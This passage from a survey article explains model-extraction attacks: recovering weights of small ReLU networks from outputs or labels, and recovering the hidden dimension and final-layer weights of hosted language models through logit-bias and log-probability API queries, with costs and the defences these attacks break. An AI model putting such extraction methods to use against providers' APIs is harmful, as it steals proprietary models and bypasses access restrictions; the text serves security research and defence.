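| 10, 20, 20, 1 | 420 | 140,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

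The largest network was trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. Recovering its weights took less than an hour and about 30 queries per parameter. On the smallest network, Rolnick and Körding's method needed about 4 million queries and was much less precise. All these results assume that the network calculates with 64-bit numbers and that the investigator knows the layer sizes, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the raw output.

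### Signs in large layers and errors in deep ones

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed how to determine the signs one neuron at a time. They start at an input where the neuron's sum is zero and make a small change, first in one direction and then in the opposite one, that affects this neuron much more than the others. The change passes through the neuron to later layers when it makes the sum positive, but ReLU blocks it when it makes the sum negative. The direction with the larger effect on the output is therefore probably the one that makes the sum positive. A single comparison can be wrong, so they combine the evidence from 200 inputs for each neuron.

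They tested the method on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The network had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million weights. They used other methods for the first and last hidden layers. Together, the methods found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a computer with 256 processor cores.

The experiment recovered only the signs and took the sizes of the weights as already known, so it did not extract a full network of 1.2 million weights. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that no existing method could have supplied those sizes, because in practice the earlier step, which recovers them, failed after about the third layer.

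Liu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. In deeper layers, the measurements often gave too few independent equations, and the attack produced a wrong list of weights instead of an incomplete one. Bends from neurons in later layers could also match by chance and be mistaken for bends in the layer under attack. They collected more measurements to complete the equations and filtered out the false matches.

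With these changes they extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each from queries alone. They recovered almost all the weights, and on 73 percent of the input space the copy's output had a relative error of at most 0.00036. The CIFAR-10 version has about 25,000 parameters, but all except about 500 are in the first layer, which receives 3,072 numbers from each photograph. This was a major advance in the depth of networks that could be extracted, although the deeper layers were tiny.

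### When only the label is visible

Many services return only the most likely class, such as "dog" or "cat". The output then has no slope to measure, and one answer from a network with ten classes contains at most 3.3 bits of information. But the investigator can find where the answer changes by starting with one input labelled "dog" and one labelled "cat" and repeatedly halving the distance between them.

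Where the predicted class changes, the logits of the two classes are equal. These points form the decision boundary. At each of them, a certain weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs is zero, so the decision boundary has the same kind of shape as the boundary of a neuron one layer further on. It consists of flat pieces and folds where it crosses the boundary of a hidden neuron.

In a network with three inputs, a fold is a straight line in the plane where some neuron switches. Many planes contain that line, but only one also contains a second line that crosses it. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) prove that in networks with at least three inputs, two folds that run in different directions from the same first-layer neuron determine its weights up to a factor.

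The first attack of this kind, published in 2024, needed exponential time to find the signs. At Eurocrypt 2025, Nicholas Carlini, Adi Shamir and three colleagues presented algorithms that run in polynomial time. To find a neuron's sign, the algorithms start at a fold and follow the decision boundary in opposite directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. The walk usually ends sooner on the side where the neuron under attack is on, because changes in its output then reach the later layers. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, describe this method as a heuristic that needs 100 to 1,000 folds per neuron.

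The 2025 experiments did not carry out the whole attack. For trained networks, the programs read slopes and neuron states from inside the network instead of estimating them from labels. The experiments also did not count the time needed to sort the folds by neuron. With a million folds, comparing every pair would have taken weeks, according to a passage from the 2025 paper quoted in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

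Ito, Miura and Todo also questioned the theoretical claim, in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). Neurons that are on for nearly every input rarely switch, so they cause hardly any folds. A polynomial limit on the number of queries is valid only if the investigator can find enough folds for every neuron with reasonable effort, and nothing in the design of a network guarantees this. To address the problem, Ito and colleagues use boundaries in the next layer to fill in the missing weights. Chen and colleagues still describe the 2025 attack as polynomial in theory, but they agree that its running time was huge in practice.

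Two groups have since made recovery more efficient. Chen and colleagues found a faster way to sort folds, which took about a minute for 2,000 folds, compared with 847 hours for the 2025 method. They then attacked a network with 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten classes, using only the labels it output, and recovered weights up to sign and scale.

| Hidden layer | Queries | Hours | Neurons recovered |
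|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 million | 0.05 | all 64 |
| Second | 1.8 billion | 4.2 | all 64 |
| Third | 4.9 billion | 6.6 | 26, where they stopped |

Ito and colleagues replaced the walk along the decision boundary with a calculation on folds already collected. At each fold, they compared the neuron's direction with those of the two flat pieces that meet there. Over many folds, the results vary more on the side where the neuron is on, which reveals the neuron's sign. With 50 folds per neuron, this method found the correct sign for 506 of 510 neurons in a digit-recognition network with layers of 128 neurons.

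Ito and colleagues then ran the complete attack from labels alone on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on digits and on pictures of clothing. They call it the first such extraction of deep networks with trained weights. The 2025 team had meanwhile added its own complete demonstration, but Ito and colleagues object that its target was a network whose weights did not come from training.

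The extracted networks gave the same label as the originals for more than 98 percent of 100,000 test inputs. These inputs were random numbers, so the figure does not directly show how often the networks agree on real images. Agreement on labels is also weaker evidence than agreement on weights, because doubling all the logits or adding the same amount to each changes no label. Biswas and colleagues obtained agreement of 98.9 to 99.9 percent on two small artificial networks, but they warn that this does not show the weights are right. Parts of their procedure also used information from inside the networks.

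### Other networks and unknown designs

The attacks of 2020 and 2023 depend on sharp corners, so they do not work on smooth functions such as tanh. Researchers have since adapted extraction to other activation functions, and Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Qi and others that considers several, including leaky ReLU. Leaky ReLU still has a corner, but it shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero, so a neuron that is off still passes on some information. In tests with privileged access, Biswas and colleagues recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of a leaky ReLU network and none in the corresponding ReLU network. Other layers and designs did not always show this advantage.

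Training a copy also works on networks without corners, and those that Beiser and colleagues recovered used a smooth function. Their copies had four times as many hidden neurons as the original, so several neurons in a copy usually learned the same weights, and merging these duplicates gave back the original neurons. They cut up, recombined and brightened or darkened 5,000 images of digits to make 180,000 queries, which they used to recover a network with a single hidden layer and about 407,000 parameters. The method requires training the copies until they match the original almost perfectly, which becomes difficult for larger networks.

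Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, apply the same small table of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. This repetition helps the investigator because folds from different neurons give information about the same kernel. Chen and colleagues used this repetition to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic digit-recognition network, from labels alone. Those layers contain about 2,550 kernel weights, and the attack took 12.7 hours and 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack that used LeNet-5's raw outputs needed about 160 million queries.

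Until 2026, nearly all attacks also assumed that the investigator knew the number of layers and the size of each. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed this assumption for fully connected ReLU networks whose raw outputs are visible. They guess that a layer has one neuron, then two, then three, and run part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is too high, every list of weights recovered for the next layer ends in one zero for each neuron that does not exist, so a guess of five for a layer of three gives two zeros. A separate test shows when the attack has reached the last hidden layer.

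The number of zeros shows how far off a guess about the network is, so the investigator can correct it. When Rejewski assumed the wrong entry drum, he could tell from the failed check only that something was wrong.

The positions of the zero weights give similar information about convolutional networks. A neuron that takes input from a patch of five by five pixels has zero weights everywhere else, so its recovered weights show the size of the patch. Comparing neighbouring neurons shows how far the patch moves from one to the next. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to recover the design of every convolutional network they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels.

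### Defences

In 2020 Carlini and colleagues suggested that a company could add noise to the outputs, return only labels, or look for signs of an attack. Returning only labels makes extraction much harder but has not prevented it in small networks.

Rounding the outputs hides the tiny differences that the original attack measures. Suppose the slope is 6 and the service rounds to two decimals. A step of 0.001 changes the output by only 0.006, which rounding can turn into 0 or 0.01. A step of 1 on the same straight piece changes it by 6, so rounding hardly matters. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Noman and others defeated rounding with such longer steps.

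TraintoDefend, published in 2025, was the first defence designed specifically against these attacks. It trains pairs of neurons to have similar weights, which should make them switch at nearly the same inputs and make their bends hard to tell apart. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours. Wu and colleagues found that the bends were usually still separate. The attack failed because its sorting rule assigned two lists of weights to the same neuron if enough of their entries agreed, so it mixed up similar neurons. Comparing all the entries raised recovery of the protected layer from 0 to 100 percent in six networks.

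Their tests did not include added noise, limits on the number of queries, or monitoring. Rolnick and Körding had already acknowledged that noise could defeat their method. Query limits look more promising against label-only attacks, which can need billions of queries, than against attacks that use raw outputs.

### What limits the size

The largest network recovered completely from outputs alone in these experiments had 407,000 parameters and a single hidden layer. The deepest had eight hidden layers but only eight neurons in each. Researchers did not try to recover a large language model, which has billions of weights and dozens of wide layers, in any of these experiments.

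More computing power would help sort the bends and run more queries, but several obstacles would remain. An error in one layer affects all the later ones, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect that considerably deeper networks may require more than 64-bit precision. Large language models usually calculate with 16 bits or fewer. Some neurons switch too rarely for anyone to find their bends, and others are never on. In a wide, deep network, the investigator also has little control over the values that reach the later layers, so some combinations of hidden values may not occur for any input.

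Language models add two further difficulties. Their activation functions are usually smooth, and their users submit text, which cannot change by a millionth.

### The same conditions as for Enigma

| Condition | Enigma in 1932 | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Known design | Rejewski knew the general layout from the commercial machine and German documents, but had to guess how the entry drum was connected | Most attacks start with the layer sizes, but Shen and colleagues recover them |
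| Exact outputs | Intercepted letters were exact unless reception was poor | Most attacks use raw outputs, and labels alone cost far more queries |
| A small change that isolates one part | The right-hand rotor turned one place while the others usually stood still | A small step across a bend switches one neuron |
| Removing a solved part | Its inverse cancelled it completely | The investigator can calculate its output but cannot set that output freely |
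| Choice of inputs | The German operators chose them | The investigator chooses them |

The two methods are most alike in how they isolate one part. Subtracting the slopes on the two sides of a bend cancels every neuron except the one that switched. Rejewski likewise removed the unknown parts behind the right-hand rotor by comparing UV and VW. The machine made the small change he needed at every key press, so he did not have to arrange it.

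Rejewski could undo a rotor completely, but an investigator can only partly undo a network's layer, because ReLU outputs zero for every neuron whose sum is negative. The investigator therefore has to find other inputs at which those neurons are active.

Choosing the inputs makes up for much of this loss. Rejewski had about 80 message openings from a day, whereas Carlini and colleagues could submit 3 million inputs to a single network and choose each one to be as useful as possible. Many of these were not images an ordinary user would send. An investigator with only a fixed list of other people's inputs and outputs would face a much harder problem. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a proof by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a two-layer network of three neurons could have produced such a list.

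## What the outputs of large language models reveal about their build, 2024 to 2026

The attacks on small ReLU networks begin at the first layer and rely on tiny changes to the input, which text does not allow. In 2024 two groups independently began with a language model's last layer, which turns the final hidden vector into logits. This layer usually just multiplies and adds, so linear algebra is enough to analyse it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the layer's size in models OpenAI was then selling, and recovered most of the information in the layer for two of them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same idea to identify models and detect changes to them.

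### Five tokens and two hidden values

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, so its last layer has two weights for each token. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each weight by the matching hidden value and adds the results. In the table, "cat" has weights 1 and 2, so if the hidden vector is (1, 1), its logit is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.

| Token | Weights | Logit for prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 1) | Logit for prompt 2, hidden vector (2, 0) | Logit for prompt 3, hidden vector (0, 2) |
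|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| dog | 3, 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| fish | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| bird | 2, −1 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| cow | −1, 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

An investigator who sees only the logits can discover that there are two hidden values. If the third column equals a times the first plus b times the second, the rows for "cat" and "dog" give 3a + 2b = 4 and 4a + 6b = 2, so a = 2 and b = −1. With these values, the formula also gives the other three logits in the third column. For "bird", for example, 2 × 1 − 4 = −2. The same method works for any later prompt, because every vector of two values is a combination of (1, 1) and (2, 0).

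If the vocabulary has l tokens and the hidden dimension is d, the weights form a table W with l rows and d columns. The logits for n prompts form the product WX, where the columns of X are the n hidden vectors. The rank of this product, which is its number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed d. With enough varied prompts, it normally reaches d and then stops growing. In a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, all later columns are therefore combinations of the first 4,096 independent ones.

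### Why the last layer has no unique form

To recover the weights as well, the investigator can use the first two columns of logits as the weights, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the first two hidden vectors. "Cat" then has the weights 3 and 2, and the third prompt has the hidden vector (2, −1), so the logit for "cat" on that prompt is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, as before. Every logit is correct, although the weights and hidden vectors differ from the originals.

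The recovered table is WG, where the columns of G are the true hidden vectors of the first two prompts. The investigator cannot undo G without having seen these vectors. The model would give the same outputs if its earlier layers produced G⁻¹x instead of x and its last layer used WG instead of W, because (WG)(G⁻¹x) = Wx. Rejewski could likewise miss a turn if two neighbouring rotor faces cancelled it out. He had only 26 possible turns to consider, whereas G can be any invertible matrix, with 1,048,576 unknown numbers for a hidden dimension of 1,024.

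The design of real models reduces this freedom somewhat. Most of them repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard length. Rotating or reflecting the vectors doesn't interfere with this step, but stretching some directions more than others does. Carlini and colleagues show that the outputs can in principle determine W up to a rotation or reflection, which leaves about half as many unknown numbers. Their efficient method, however, recovers W only up to an arbitrary invertible G.

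### From probabilities to logits

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete lists of logits. In early 2024, OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which let programs use its hosted models, could return the logarithms of the five highest token probabilities. It also let users add a number between −100 and 100, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens, for example to block unwanted words.

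An investigator could recover a model's logits from an API that returned the top five log probabilities and let users add a bias to chosen tokens. Converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit, so the difference between two tokens stays the same. A large bias can push four unlikely tokens into the top five, next to the token that was already first. If a token with a bias of 20 ends up 13 above the first token, its original logit was 7 below. Repeating this with four new tokens at a time gives the logits for the whole vocabulary, apart from a constant that does not affect the probabilities. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding just the hidden dimension takes fewer queries per prompt, because the investigator needs only slightly more tokens than there are hidden values.

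Rounding adds a complication, since it makes almost every column slightly unpredictable. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the singular values of the table, which measure how far its columns extend in each independent direction. These values fall sharply where the real directions end and the rounding errors begin. On open models with known dimensions, the method was nearly exact:

| Model | Nominal hidden dimension | Measured |
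|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The exception, GPT-2 Small, has 768 hidden values, but at its default precision its final vectors span only 757 dimensions. The method measured this smaller number, which is how many dimensions the model effectively used. When Carlini and colleagues ran the model at 64-bit precision, the missing dimensions appeared, though about a dozen were very weak.

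With OpenAI's permission, they then tried the method on five of its models. The hidden dimension was 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and OpenAI confirmed all three. Recovering the whole last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. After the researchers aligned the recovered weights with the real ones using the best G, the typical error was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models. They also correctly measured the hidden dimension of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish the numbers. They estimated that extracting the last layers of those two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do it.

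Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension. The singular values of nearly 6,000 outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the measured dimension larger. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the gap. The guess is plausible but uncertain, since babbage-002's dimension, 1,536, is not a power of two.

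The logits also contain a clue to the last rescaling step. One common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the hidden values, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed vector, which hides the loss. Subtracting the average column of logits from every column cancels the fixed vector, so the measured dimension falls by one. With another version, RMSNorm, it does not fall. Carlini and colleagues found the drop in ada and babbage, which fits OpenAI's earlier use of LayerNorm in GPT-2.

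### After the providers restricted their APIs

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences, such as refusing queries that combine a bias with log probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. A provider could also add false dimensions filled with random noise. The researchers demonstrated this by making GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions, so even a clear measurement may give the wrong size.

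Restrictions vary among providers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. Each endpoint is an address where one provider offers one model. Of the 710 they could reach, 164 returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities. But without a bias, different prompts produce different top tokens, so these short lists leave most of the table empty.

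Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assumed an even more limited API, which accepts no bias and returns the log probability of only the token it picks. They say that most commercial providers now impose these limits. Their method, NightVision, gradually fills the table by sending each prompt repeatedly, since tokens are picked at random and different replies can reveal the log probabilities of different tokens.

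This takes a very large number of replies unless the probabilities are spread widely. NightVision therefore sets the temperature to 2, which means the program divides the logits by 2 before calculating probabilities. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, this lowers the first token's probability from 67 to 51 percent. The prompts matter even more. NightVision searches for five-character strings, drawn from Braille, emoji, Arabic and other sets, after which no single token is very likely to come next. In one example, the 100 most likely tokens together had a probability of only 14 percent at a temperature of 2.

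Ellis and colleagues used 20,000 such prompts and up to a million replies to each. They removed prompts and tokens with missing entries until they had a complete table. They then looked for the bend in the table's spectrum, a list of values that serves the same purpose as the singular values. The bend is much less sharp than in the 2024 attack. NightVision rounds its estimate of the dimension up to a multiple of 128 because most designers choose such dimensions.

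NightVision estimates the number of layers from how long the model takes to respond to long prompts. For such prompts, the response time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, the hidden dimension and the square of the prompt's length. Ellis and colleagues fit this relation to open models with known designs, then solve it for the unknown number of layers. They calculate the parameter count by assuming a design like that of Meta's Llama models. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000, their formula gives about 8 billion parameters.

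They tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters, which they ran themselves.

| Property | Average error |
|---|---|
| Hidden dimension, all models | 23 percent |
| Hidden dimension, mixture-of-experts models | 9 percent |
| Layers and parameters, models of at least 3 billion parameters | about 53 percent |

Ellis and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension exactly for four of the 32 models and within 10 percent for twelve, but their worst errors were between 49 and 64 percent. For models below 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the layer and parameter counts were often off by more than 100 percent. They also found that the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different timing relation from the others, so an investigator who does not know a model's family may apply the wrong one.

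NightVision typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times the cost of the 2024 attack. At $3 per million tokens, this would cost $1.2 million. It shows that restricted outputs still contain information about a model's size, but its estimates are rough, and the tests did not include a commercial model. Ellis and colleagues describe a cheaper approach by Li, who estimates parameter counts from how many obscure facts a model can recall. That approach needs only text output, but it has to be calibrated on models of known size.

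### Attention heads with freely chosen inputs

None of these methods recovers the attention layers. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that chosen vectors can recover a single attention head, but their proof relies on calculating score differences from exact outputs. If the head returns 10 for one vector alone, 2 for another and 8 for both together, their attention weights must be 0.75 and 0.25, so their scores differ by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Each difference gives a linear equation for the head's unknown parameters, so enough queries determine them all.

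In large models, a head usually works with far fewer dimensions than the hidden vector, for example 128 instead of 4,096. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the number of queries then grows in proportion to the product of the two dimensions (128 × 4,096, about 520,000) instead of the square of the larger one (4,096², about 17 million).

The result also extends to a head followed by a small ReLU network without bias terms. The investigator sends each input twice, the second time with every sign reversed. The attention weights stay the same because each score multiplies two vectors and both change sign. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the second output from the first removes the effect of ReLU and leaves an ordinary attention head to solve. Recovering the ReLU network itself requires a separate method.

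Recovery is harder when the outputs are inexact. An attention weight of 0.999 corresponds to a score difference of 6.9, and one of 0.9999 to 9.2, so a tiny error in the output can become a large error in the inferred score. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by choosing inputs that keep the weights near the middle of their range. They prove that approximate recovery is then possible if the errors are small enough. Under stronger assumptions, they prove that it is possible even if the investigator learns only whether each output is positive.

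The proofs do not cover a hosted language model. Its users send tokens, and no token is the negative of another. It also has dozens of layers with many attention heads each, and the outputs do not necessarily determine the weights of those heads.

### Whether a hosted model stays the same

All these methods assume that the same machine answers every query. Rejewski could rely on this because the German army did not rewire its rotors. A hosted model's replies vary partly by design, since the program picks tokens at random. This randomness does not harm methods based on probabilities, and NightVision depends on it. At a temperature of 0, the program picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

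Even with random sampling turned off, a large language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The post concludes that the variation comes mainly from the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025).

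In *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, msuiche reports that researchers at Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and received 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Once two replies differ in one token, the difference can grow because the model continues each reply from a different text.

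Providers can prevent this by fixing the order of the calculations, but doing so slows the model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines' version.

Finlayson and colleagues had already met this problem in OpenAI's API, which seemed to choose among several slightly different sets of outputs. They used the gap between the two most likely tokens to identify which set a reply came from. With four sets, collecting one full column took an estimated 133,000 queries instead of 25,000. The hidden dimension can still be recovered despite such variation because it depends on a pattern across thousands of outputs. The variation would disrupt an attack that compares outputs from two nearly identical inputs much more.

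Larger changes happen when a provider alters the model or the software around it. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the average log probabilities from one day to the next. They identified 37 suspected changes, including 34 in models with public weights and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, so the changed outputs do not necessarily mean that the models changed.

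A later test, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), works without log probabilities. It uses prompts after which two tokens are almost tied for first place. Repeating such a prompt at a temperature of 0 sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens disappears from the outputs. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the test detected persistent changes in 8.

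One of these cases has a documented cause. On 29 January 2026 the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Its public changelog recorded the switch, but a program still using the old name would have received answers from the new model. Requests can also be misrouted by accident. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025, including routing errors, that affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. In three other incidents that year, the Grok chatbot on X ran with altered system prompts, the standing instructions that a provider places before a conversation.

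Such changes are most likely to affect long experiments. NightVision sends up to 20 billion requests, which would take about 230 days at a thousand requests a second. The endpoints in the 2025 study changed 0.86 times a year on average. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one during those 230 days would be about 40 percent.

Some of what an investigator has recovered may still be valid after the provider makes a change. The space in which a model's logits lie depends only on its last layer. If the logits change but stay in the same space, Finlayson and colleagues infer that the provider changed the hidden instructions or retrained only earlier layers. If the space changes, the last layer has changed too. To test how distinctive these spaces are, they compared copies of a small Pythia model saved at successive stages of training. An output from one copy did not fit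 the space of the copy before or after it.

### How much of the model these methods recover

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B it has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2 percent of the total, and in LLaMA 65B its share is 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the layer before the last, because the calculations there are not linear. NightVision estimates three numbers about a model's size and recovers no weights.

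The last layer shows which hidden vectors favour which tokens. In the five-token example, it shows that the vector (1, 1) makes "dog" the likeliest next word, but not why the first prompt led to that vector. Logits can reveal more about the prompt. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers given only the 20 highest logits did better than chance at predicting details of an input that the question had not asked about. Such a detail may be in the hidden vector without affecting the answer. Neither these details nor the model's dimensions and last-layer weights show how the model reaches an answer.

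## Using structured prompts to find out which method a model uses

A language model that answers 95 to "36 + 59" may have carried a digit, retrieved a memorised sum, or done something else, and the answer alone doesn't show which. But methods that agree on most inputs can still fail on different ones, or differ in which inputs give the right answer a higher logit. An investigator who can choose the prompts can look for inputs that reveal these differences.

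Structured prompts vary in how much they reveal. Some show only that a model can do something, such as copy earlier text. Others narrow the possibilities to a class of methods that would all produce the same pattern of outputs. To identify the steps by which the model turns an input into an output (its mechanism), an investigator also has to rule out the other methods in that class.

### Random tokens repeated once

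The closest counterpart to the German operators' doubled key is a list of random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself. As the model processes this sequence, a researcher records the probability it gives to each correct next token. The prediction error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. It is 0 when the probability is 1, and 0.69 when the probability is one half.

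In the first copy of the list, no method can do better than chance on average. With a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens, assigning each the same probability gives a loss of 10.8. The first token of the second copy is just as unpredictable, but after that a model that can look back and copy may bring its loss close to 0. The model can't be relying on sequences it learned in training, because the list is new. Ordinary text gives weaker evidence, since a model that continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat" may be copying an earlier sentence or may have learned a common phrase. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives this kind of confusion as one reason for using random tokens.

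The sudden fall in loss therefore shows that the model copies from its context, but not how. A prompt with an imperfect copy can distinguish between two rules that both work on a perfect copy. Suppose the list is k t m r w, and the second copy leaves out the m, so that it begins k t r. A model that finds the earlier r and predicts the token after it will correctly predict w. A model that always repeats the token five places before the one it is predicting will predict r. The test doesn't show which parts of the model carry out the rule.

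Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for those parts in models whose internals they could inspect (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They studied induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it. This takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector. The head in the later layer attends to tokens whose record matches the current token. When the current token is r, it attends to w, because w's vector contains a record of r.

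Olsson and colleagues could not have located these heads from outputs, because the logits combine the contributions of every head and layer. They found them by checking where each head attended in a repeated random list. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations across 34 models, each time switching off a part and measuring what changed. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size, but acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

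Later ablations support a different explanation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that in-context learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry information about the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. These heads overlap little with induction heads and lie slightly deeper in the model.

Even literal copying can involve more than one kind of head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) ends a repeated list with either random tokens or a word made of several tokens. It then patches one head at a time, copying the head's activity from one run of the model into another. Some heads mainly raise the probability of the next token, while others raise the probability of later tokens in the same word. The copied text would look the same in both cases.

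Godey and Artzi (2026) show in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that the parts can differ even more. They trained models with an extra output component that copies a token by pointing to its earlier position. On sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size, but they copied better. The ordinary models got worse as the copies grew longer. At 2,048 tokens, one had a loss of 13.8 on the second copy, worse than the 10.8 it would get by treating every token as equally likely. The repeated list therefore measures how well a model can copy, and only at the lengths tested.

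### Two ways to add on a dial

Modular addition allows a closer comparison of two complete methods than copying, which involves a simple rule. It wraps round like the hours on a clock, so on a twelve-hour dial, 10 + 4 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add this way on a dial of 59 numbers. The networks learned to represent each number as a point on a circle, and the paper describes two ways of combining the points.

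The clock method adds the angles. On a twelve-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 4 is at 120. Their sum is 420 degrees, or 60 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and attention layers can do this multiplication.

The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies towards 7, as does the one between 9 and 5, while the midpoint between 11 and 3 lies towards 1. All three are on the line through 1 and 7, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. The network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

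A midpoint close to the centre is close to every line, so the pizza method gives the right answer a lower logit when the two numbers are far apart on the dial. The formulas of Zhong and colleagues give these relative values for four sums with the same answer:

| Sum | Distance apart | Clock: logit of the answer 2 | Pizza: logit of the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
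| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

For 10 + 4, the midpoint is at the centre, so the pizza method can't be used to distinguish between the answers. The trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles. A complete pizza network rarely makes a mistake, so its final answers reveal little about its method, but its logits still depend on how far apart the two numbers are on each circle.

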